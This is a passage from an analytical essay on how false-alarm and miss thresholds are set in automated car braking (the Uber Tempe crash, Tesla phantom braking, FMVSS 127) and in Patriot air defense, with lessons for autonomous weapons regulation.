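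Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said emergency maneuvers were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation." A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

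Uber told the NTSB that its reason was concern about false alarms. The email's argument is broader and applies even to real hazards, on the assumption that the operator would already have responded to them. Yet Uber had removed the second operator at about the same time.

Comfort and safety both favor less hard braking, so the setting alone doesn't show which was the reason for it. The two-day gap is suggestive, but the engineers may have been planning the change for longer. Uber also used the setting on ordinary test trips, when there was nobody to impress, which fits the safety explanation somewhat better. Employees' accounts of cars stopping for the shadows of tree branches also fit that explanation better, although Uber said the cars stopped only for actual branches. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a shorter article by Matousek and Bort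 from the same reporting, states more firmly that the wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive, but it adds no independent evidence.

Some employees blamed the demonstration ride, but one engineer blamed poor communication and said that a team might not know another had disabled a feature. If the engineer is right, even people inside Uber did not always know the settings their work depended on. The product team's document dealt with riders' comfort and the engineers' email dealt with other drivers, and neither, as Business Insider describes them, mentions pedestrians.

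### Tesla's updates and NHTSA's investigations

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes safety standards, tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall, but it does not approve a model in advance. Where no standard applies, the manufacturer chooses the threshold.

Tesla can then change that threshold overnight by sending new software to its cars. If an update corrects a safety defect, the company must file a recall report, as it did in October 2021. It needs no approval for an update it regards as an ordinary improvement. An owner may notice that the car brakes for shadows less often, but cannot tell whether it has also become slower to brake for pedestrians.

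NHTSA therefore mostly judges thresholds by the harm they have caused, as it did in the phantom-braking case. This leaves engineers free to improve their systems, but it can be very slow. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes an investigation of Freightliner trucks that NHTSA opened in May 2023, after 18 complaints of emergency braking with nothing in the road. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a travel lane. In November 2026 the investigation was still open.

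### The American braking standard

The United States has a standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but carmakers do not have to meet it yet. Congress ordered the standard in 2021, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created it as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. AEB must work at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a dummy vehicle or pedestrian, including a pedestrian in the dark.

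The standard also limits false alarms. In one test, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel trench plate, which is often used to cover unsafe pavement during road construction. The plate can return a strong radar echo even though a car can safely drive over it. In the other test, the car passes between two stationary dummy vehicles. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

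That limit is about 2.5 m/s², enough to slow a car by 5.5 mph in one second. Tesla owners described losing 10 mph over three seconds, which would fall within the limit, and 20 mph in one second, which would far exceed it. The limit is a sensible application of the decision rule because it allows only gentle mistakes.

Two test-track scenarios, however, can't establish a false-alarm rate. A car that brakes needlessly for one steel plate in 100 will pass a single run 99% of the time. A laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Shadows and oncoming trucks would need separate tests. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data on AEB activations as an alternative to the tests. Those records could have let regulators estimate the rate on real roads, but the final standard does not require them.

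UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, takes a different approach:

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | No contact at up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes | No contact at up to about 25 mph; at 37 mph, an impact at up to 22 mph is allowed |
| Failed test runs | None allowed | Up to 10% in the vehicle tests and 10% in the pedestrian tests |
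| Needless braking | Two track tests with a limit of 0.25 g | A general duty to avoid it, which the manufacturer must demonstrate |
| Off switch | No switch whose only purpose is to turn off AEB, except for law enforcement | Allowed, but AEB comes back on at the next start |
| Approval | The manufacturer certifies the car, and NHTSA may test it later | A national authority approves the model before sale |

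The UN regulation is less strict about misses and allows some failed test runs, in recognition that a detector will sometimes fail. It also lets drivers turn off a system that brakes too readily. The American standard is much stricter and doesn't let drivers turn the system off, so a badly chosen threshold would do more damage under it.

### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers object mainly to the requirement to avoid contact at high speed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, reports that their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, considers this practically impossible with available technology. The group also says that cars built to the standard would brake unpredictably and that manufacturers might withdraw some models.

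High speed could cause needless braking because the system must brake while the driver still has time to steer around the obstacle. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking 1.4 seconds before it would reach the vehicle at 50 mph, but only 0.7 seconds before at 25 mph. Steering around the vehicle takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed, assuming a sideways movement of 2 meters at 5 m/s². At 25 mph, the system can therefore wait until it is too late to steer, but at 50 mph it must brake half a second before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. That driver would see the braking as unnecessary, even though the obstacle was real.

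Better sensors would not remove this problem, because the uncertainty is about what the driver will do. But the objection does not show that the standard's costs outweigh its benefits. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. Most of that cost is for software, and the rest is for adding radar as a second sensor on the 5% of new vehicles that need it. NHTSA puts the net benefits between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion.

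Those net benefits equal the estimated benefits minus the cost of software and radars, so needless braking does not appear as a separate cost. If Americans buy about 15 million new light vehicles a year, the net benefit is about $390 to $480 per vehicle. If an average false emergency stop cost $50 in fright and added crash risk (an invented figure), the standard would still be worthwhile unless it caused more than about eight to ten extra false stops over the life of each vehicle. That seems like a lot, but nobody has published how many extra false stops the standard would cause.

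Carmakers have had some success in changing the standard. They petitioned NHTSA in June 2024, and the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected a pedestrian test and denied most other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The alliance sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

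On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. The 2029 date remains the law until the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. In early tests, 2025 models had not consistently avoided contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA also asked the public for data on false braking and its dangers, which suggests that it still lacks good figures on that side of the trade-off.

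Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all light vehicles. But the pledge covers only low-speed braking, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, outside that range. If the rule would save 362 lives a year, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if many cars meet the standard early.

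### Four decisions behind a Patriot launch

In air defense, no public standard sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. The threshold results from four kinds of decision, usually made by different people:

| Decision | Who makes it | Where it is recorded | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The manufacturer and the army office that buys the weapon | Software and technical documents, mostly classified | Some engineers and officers |
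| Doctrine and training | The army that operates the weapon | Manuals and exercises | Its own soldiers and, in part, its allies |
| Rules of engagement and weapons control status | The commander of the campaign and subordinate commanders | Orders, usually classified | The forces under their command |
| The decision to fire | The crew | Recorded data and witness statements | Investigators, after the event |

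The loss of Tornado ZG710 in 2003 involved all four. The Ministry of Defence summary criticizes the computer's broad criteria but does not say whether Raytheon or the US Army chose them. The Army had fully trained the crew by its own standards, but the training covered generic threats and paid little attention to Iraq's weapons or to recognizing false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defense.

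Ordering the strictest weapons control status would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Even "weapons hold" permits a crew to fire in self-defense, and this crew believed a missile was coming at its own battery. For a shot in self-defense, the effective threshold was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which a commander could not tighten by radio.

Command of Patriot was also split. A US Air Force general, with a senior British officer on his staff, led an air operations center in Saudi Arabia that coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defense. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriot batteries. Liaison officers connected the two headquarters.

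The British board described this arrangement as standard practice and did not name it as a cause, but it found failures on both sides. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the batteries were and where their missiles could reach. The Army battery lacked the unencrypted IFF codes. The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading. The air planners and the Patriot battalion each had information that could have made the other's work safer, and the senior RAF officer who reviewed the inquiry asked for closer liaison between the commands.

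Splitting the decision also makes it easy for each party to rely on someone else's caution. Programmers can leave the criteria broad because a crew will check the result, while trainers can teach the crew to trust the software because engineers have tested it. A commander who permits self-defense may assume that the programmers and trainers have done their work. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but together they can leave nobody responsible for how often the whole system fires at a friendly aircraft.

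### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define a single appropriate level for all weapons.

It requires developers to verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes. Operators must have controls and displays they can understand, and the armed services must provide training and doctrine for using the weapon.

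Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers include the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the directive exempts several categories, including operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft, would probably be exempt from the senior review when it protects a base from missiles in automatic mode.

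The directive does not require a program to state its expected error rates. It directs developers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement, but it sets no acceptable probability and no method for weighing those failures against missed attacks. Separate classified requirements for a particular weapon may contain such figures. A reviewer who followed only the directive could approve a system without knowing whether it would mistakenly fire on one in 1,000 friendly flights or one in a million.

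There may be good reasons to leave out a single false-alarm rate. The rate depends on the traffic, as Patriot's move from Europe to the Gulf showed, and a figure measured at a test range may be very wrong in a war. But a program could state a rate for each expected setting and what would make it invalid. For Patriot in 2003, that would have meant estimating how often the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile when friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

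### Who pays for each error

On the road, a false alarm first endangers the car's occupants and the driver behind. The danger can be greater with trucks. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for truckers, describes a driver whose emergency brakes engaged falsely on a snowy Michigan highway. The truck jackknifed and nearly hit a median. An association of independent truckers has opposed a proposal to require automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks, partly because a false alarm could stop an 80,000-pound vehicle.

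A missed detection can injure the people in the car, but pedestrians have much less protection and did not buy the system. In 2019, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 6,272 pedestrians, 77% of them in the dark. NHTSA doubted that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians would spread through the market as quickly as braking for other vehicles had, because it protects people outside the car. Buyers experience every needless stop and can complain or choose another brand, while a pedestrian whom the car nearly hits usually never learns which software was driving it.

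A manufacturer that adjusts the threshold until customers stop complaining will therefore count nearly all the annoyance of false alarms but only part of the harm from misses. A public standard partly corrects this. Anyone could comment on NHTSA's 2023 proposal for FMVSS 127, and the agency received more than 1,000 comments. But carmakers can afford engineers and lawyers to argue their side for years, while future crash victims do not know they will be victims.

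In air defense, the bias is the opposite, toward firing. A missed threat can kill the soldiers or civilians the battery is defending, and sometimes its own crew, while a false alarm can kill people in an aircraft the crew may never see. The crew that fired on ZG710 believed their own lives were at stake, which gave them a strong reason to fire quickly. The Tornado's crew had no part in choosing American classification criteria or Patriot doctrine, although their air force had officers at the air operations center.

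Airline passengers have even less say. The people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 had no representative in the American chain of command and could not have known how the Vincennes's crew would interpret an aircraft that did not reply. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. Compensation after a false alarm gives passengers no influence over how the threshold is set.

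### Prosecutions and lawsuits

In the Tempe case, criminal liability fell on the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez. A prosecutor from another Arizona county, who took over the case because of a potential conflict of interest, decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family.

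Vasquez was responsible for not watching the road, and she could be convicted of that even if the software was also at fault. But her case did little to examine the decisions that had left hard braking to her. Other companies could conclude that having a human operator reduces their legal risk, even if that person has too little time to prevent a crash.

The military cases had even fewer legal consequences. American and British inquiries found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battalion. Pilot Nathan White's widow sued Raytheon, alleging defects in Patriot. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the case in 2008, so no trial examined whether the design was defective.

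A 1988 U.S. Supreme Court decision also lets a military contractor escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Carmakers do not get the same protection simply by meeting a federal safety standard. Because government approval of a weapon can block lawsuits, it matters a great deal whether officials look closely at error rates before approving it.

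### Secrecy and outside approval

Engineers and officers have real arguments for keeping these decisions, since they know the equipment best and may need to change a setting within hours. Tesla corrected its faulty October 2021 update in about a day, and the false braking could have lasted longer if a regulator had needed to approve the correction first. In 1991, the software that would have let the battery at Dhahran track the Scud arrived one day too late. An extra approval could have been deadly if it had delayed a correction that would otherwise have arrived in time.

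Regulators may also lack the staff for the job. Land Line cites a congressional report showing that by 2022 NHTSA had issued only six of the 22 rules Congress ordered from it between 2012 and 2015. The agency's staff has shrunk by 30% from its 2024 peak. An understaffed agency that had to approve every software update might delay good changes or approve bad ones without understanding them.

Secrecy is easier to justify in air defense than in automated driving. An enemy who knows the speed and descent angle at which Patriot classifies an object as a missile can plan an attack to avoid them. The shadows and plastic bags that a car has to classify don't change in response to what its maker publishes. A company may still want to hide its methods from competitors, but it can report how often its cars brake unnecessarily or miss an obstacle without publishing its code.

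Publishing an air defense battery's miss rate for each kind of missile would tell an enemy which kind to use. The rate at which the battery misidentifies friendly aircraft is much less useful to an attacker, and it is the figure allied pilots most need. If even that rate is too sensitive to publish, reviewers with security clearances could examine it, including officers from the air forces whose crews fly past the battery.

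The main argument for outside approval is that the people who choose a threshold usually bear only some of its errors. Uber's product team had reason to care about passengers, and a Patriot crew has reason to care about its own survival. Outsiders may also ask obvious questions that insiders have stopped asking. For example, before the war, a Royal Air Force officer with access to Patriot's criteria could have asked whether those criteria matched Iraq's weapons.

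An outside body could approve maximum rates for false alarms and misses in stated conditions, rather than every setting, and require the developer to report the measured rates. Engineers could then change the software freely as long as both rates stayed within their limits. If a change reduced false alarms but pushed misses over the limit, they would have to restore the old setting or explain to the regulator or commander why the extra misses were worth accepting.

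## What the driving cases can show about autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Patriot's automatic mode comes close to this. People who write about these weapons have drawn lessons from cars and from air defense, but rarely from both together.

### Who makes the comparison

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, makes the most direct argument from cars to weapons. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four groups: possible false detections (50%), mishandled actions by other road users (33%), missed detections (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). Cummings expects AI in weapons to fail in similar ways, and recommends much more physical testing instead of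 a ban.

Her figures probably overstate the share of crashes due to false detections. The crashes in that group are ones in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind after it braked hard, but rear-end collisions also make up about 30% of human drivers' crashes. At that rate, we would expect about 21 rear-end crashes alongside the 50 other crashes in every hundred, so only about 29 of the 50 rear-end crashes need a special explanation. Some of those may have followed braking that was correct but surprised the driver behind. The shares also don't measure how often each error occurs, because a needless stop causes a crash only if someone is following too closely.

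Two of her claims about Tesla are also too strong. She writes that NHTSA investigated phantom braking because of several deaths and serious injuries, but the document she cites comes from its inquiry into Autopilot and inattentive drivers. NHTSA ended its phantom-braking investigation without identifying a collision. She also says that no solution is known, yet reports of phantom braking in Teslas had almost stopped by 2026, though whatever reduced them may also have increased misses.

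Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, uses driving to argue that it is unreasonable to expect an operator to do nothing 99% of the time and then suddenly intervene. He made this point to Breaking Defense and chose the case studies for its 2017 article, including a Tesla Autopilot crash and the loss of Air France 447, an airliner that crashed after its autopilot disconnected. According to C4ISRNET's *4 ways AI can let humans down on the battlefield*, he and Michael Horowitz also cite a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida as a warning about users who misunderstand a system's limits.

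In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cataloged 28 air-defense systems and studied the Patriot fratricides and three airliner shootdowns, including the one by the Vincennes. They argue that these systems have made a very limited human role seem normal, without governments openly agreeing to it. They want international law to require that operators understand how a weapon selects targets, know the wider situation and can question the machine.

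*Machine Failing* (2024) blames the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns largely on how the military develops software. It argues that the Patriot failure came from a disconnect between soldiers and contractors, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. Hawley's account suggests that both the culture and the disconnect mattered. He describes poor Army training, as well as developers who kept looking for technical fixes to known classification errors but never fully corrected them.

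*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) is unusual in covering both automated driving and air defense. It uses Tesla drivers to illustrate errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and Patriot crews to illustrate errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Errors of omission correspond to the problem of backing up a machine set to act rarely, and errors of commission to that of backing up one set to act readily.

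Kelsey Atherton's 2022 Brookings article, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, discusses the loss of Tornado ZG710 and then weapons that use machine learning. It quotes Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who warns that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. Atherton applies his quoted remarks, which are about autonomous systems in general, to Patriot.

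More recent work makes similar arguments. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the debate for treating autonomy as a future problem, although Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have had it for decades. The group calls for weapons to be certified before the military awards a contract. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes operators of a medical radiation machine who saw so many meaningless error messages that they routinely dismissed them. One operator repeatedly gave a patient overdoses without knowing it.

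### What the two fields share

The reason to compare automated driving with air defense is that organizations in both fields behaved similarly, whether the sensor was a camera or a radar. Uber and Ford restrained braking to avoid false alarms, and commanders restrained Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft. They had seen the false alarms, but the misses that restraint might cause were still hypothetical. Designers in both fields also left difficult cases to a person with very little time, and the errors killed people who had no say in the settings.

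Carmakers also have advantages that armies lack, including data from millions of daily trips and complaints from customers. If carmakers still choose settings that work badly, armies will probably not choose better ones with less information.

The resemblance is incomplete, because Patriot's designers and trainers originally favored firing. Commanders restrained the system only after the first fratricide. The driving cases are therefore better evidence of how organizations react to visible errors than of where a military will first set its threshold.

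### Five differences

**Base rates.** Real emergencies are always rare on the road, but the share of hostile tracks in the sky can change within an hour. The detector from the first section has a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At Patriot's 2003 base rate of about one missile for every 4,600 friendly sorties, fewer than one in five of its alarms would be true. In a raid where half the tracks are hostile, 999 in 1,000 alarms would be true. Driving therefore resembles air defense when most tracks are friendly, but not during a mass attack.

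When a detection is uncertain, a car can usually slow down as a safe default, but an air defense battery that holds fire may be hit, along with the people it is defending. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that ship self-defense systems, which must react faster than people can, may work better without a human in the loop.

Even pulling over, normally the safe choice for a car, sometimes causes harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. As Cummings recounts, the Cruise car braked but hit her, failed to detect her underneath it, and pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

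Some weapons do have a safe default. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, can usually fly on without attacking. Larry Lewis, whose 2019 report Brookings quotes, recommends "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed machine can move closer to a possible threat and risk being destroyed, because no crew would die with it. In this respect, an attack drone is more like a car than Patriot is. Holding back can still be dangerous, since a drone that does not attack an enemy radar may leave friendly pilots at risk.

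A false slowdown is much easier to cancel than a missile in flight, and a car can brake gradually, whereas a missile launch has no partial version. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for gentle braking can therefore also be acceptable for radio warnings and for preparing launchers, but not for firing.

Everyday driving produces far more data on errors than air defense does. NHTSA could count about 25,900 reports of false slowing. Patriot had two fratricides in 41,000 sorties, which is consistent with a true rate between one in 5,700 and one in 170,000, at 95% confidence and assuming independent errors. Patriot also stopped all nine missiles, but a system with a true hit rate of 72% would do that about one time in 20. According to Cummings, armed forces also rarely share performance data.

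Armies could narrow this gap by running a battery's software with the launchers disconnected while ordinary air traffic flies past, and counting how many friendly flights it classifies as missiles. Measuring how many missiles it fails to identify would still require test launches, and peacetime traffic would not reproduce the interference between batteries that may have created false tracks in 2003. Cummings makes a similar point about simulation, noting that developers had not anticipated needless braking as a major cause of crashes until their cars were on real roads.

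Drivers can complain to a regulator in their own country, but passengers on a foreign airliner have no similar way to complain about the battery that fires on them. In January 2020, an Iranian battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Bode and Watts recount that the head of Iran's civil aviation authority first called a missile strike scientifically impossible, and that officials admitted it three days after the crash. If a weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier in a remote area, the error may go unreported, so the weapon's recorded false-alarm rate could be zero. Drivers' complaints get errors counted, which is a reason to expect less correction when the people affected cannot complain.

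An enemy may also disguise its missiles or create false targets on purpose, which pedestrians and plastic bags do not do.

### Hand-written rules and learned perception

One argument for using driving cases is that modern cars recognize objects with neural networks, which learn from examples, as many future weapons will. Older air defense systems such as Patriot use rules that people wrote. Cummings says the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, so Patriot remains the closer precedent for most weapons now in service. Cars are more relevant to the systems developers want to add.

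Accounts of Patriot often blur this distinction. Bode and Watts write that its targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set," but the British summary they cite describes programmed classification criteria. Brookings uses Patriot's errors to illustrate how hard it is to get accurate training data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* lists the loss of ZG710 as a failure of an AI system and wrongly names the US Air Force as its operator.

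People can find mistakes in written criteria by reading them. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad for Iraq. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so engineers have to find its errors by testing it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that a self-driving car can behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle.

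The driving cases also contain plenty of hand-written rules, and each part supports a different inference:

| Part of the case | Rule or learned | What it suggests about weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's action suppression | Rule | A fixed delay holds back correct responses as well as false ones, in old and new weapons alike |
| Herzberg's changing labels | Learned | A weapon's classifier may change its answer from one moment to the next |
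| Loss of her tracking history | Rule | Software that uses a classifier should keep earlier evidence when the label changes |
| Tesla's false braking with cameras | Learned | Harmless scenes that engineers never listed may set off a weapon |
| Patriot's missile criteria | Rule | A definition that is too broad for the local threat will include friendly aircraft |

Tesla's false braking is most relevant to weapons that recognize targets in images. From a drone, a person with a shovel may look much like one with a rifle. Radar measures speed and path directly, and very few harmless objects move like a ballistic missile, so we can learn little about radar from shadows that confuse a car's cameras. Holland Michel's point about data makes the warning stronger for image recognition, because an army can't collect pictures of its next war the way carmakers can collect pictures of the roads where their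 cars will drive.

Cummings also opposes using generative AI in weapons. Her argument against it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so it needs new evidence.

A safeguard that depends on a label can fail when the label is wrong, whether the label comes from a rule or a neural network. Brookings reports that the Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, but that crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had classified ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile, so the manual-mode rule for aircraft would not have protected it.

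### One delay in Tempe, another in Kuwait

Whether a system should wait before acting depends on the case. Uber's one-second wait removed almost any chance of helping Herzberg, but the British board thought a delay in Kuwait would probably have led Patriot to reclassify the Tornado.

Suppose a system has detected a possible threat and must either act now or wait for a fixed time. Waiting has the lower expected cost when

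> r × (1 − q) × C(false alarm) > s × q × C(miss)

Here q is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the threat is real, r is the share of false alarms that the wait would correct, and s is the share of real threats that the system could stop now but not after the wait. The left side is the harm avoided by not acting on false alarms, and the right side is the harm from real threats that get through.

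In Tempe, braking immediately with the newer jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed by about 16 mph. Waiting a second before braking would have reduced it by less than 1 mph. If lost braking counts as a partial miss, s was above 0.9. r cannot exceed 1, even with a perfect check. With both values close to 1, the condition for waiting is nearly the same as the condition for not braking hard at all.

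Suppose the crew in Kuwait had a minute, that a 20-second wait would have corrected 60% of false alarms and let 5% of real missiles through, and that a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm. (All these numbers except the minute are invented.) If the only choices were firing immediately and never firing, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile was above about 2%. With the option to wait, they should fire immediately only above about 19%. Between those figures, waiting 20 seconds is better than firing immediately or never firing.

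The result depends heavily on the time available. Hawley estimated that the crew had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case. If he is right, a 20-second wait would have let every real missile through, leaving the crew in the same position as Uber's car. A shorter check might still have helped, but only if the Tornado's path changed enough in a few seconds to show that it was an aircraft.

"Wait for confirmation" is therefore not a general safety rule. Before choosing a delay, a designer needs to know how late the action would still work and how quickly it becomes less effective before then. A ballistic missile and a slow drone allow very different delays. The designer also needs to know the base rate and how much harm each kind of error would do. In the Kuwait example, the same wait is right when the chance of a real missile is 10% and wrong when it is 50%.

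The designer must also know whether waiting will bring new evidence. It may not if interference keeps producing the same false track. The crew that shot down Flight 752 had about ten seconds to interpret their data, according to Bode and Watts, and tried and failed to reach their commanders. The airliner was in a civilian corridor, and its speed and altitude did not match a cruise missile's. A link to air traffic information could have helped the crew more than a few extra seconds with their own radar.

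Finally, the designer should consider what the system can do while it waits. A car can brake gently to gain time to check a detection, but an air defense crew cannot slow an incoming missile.
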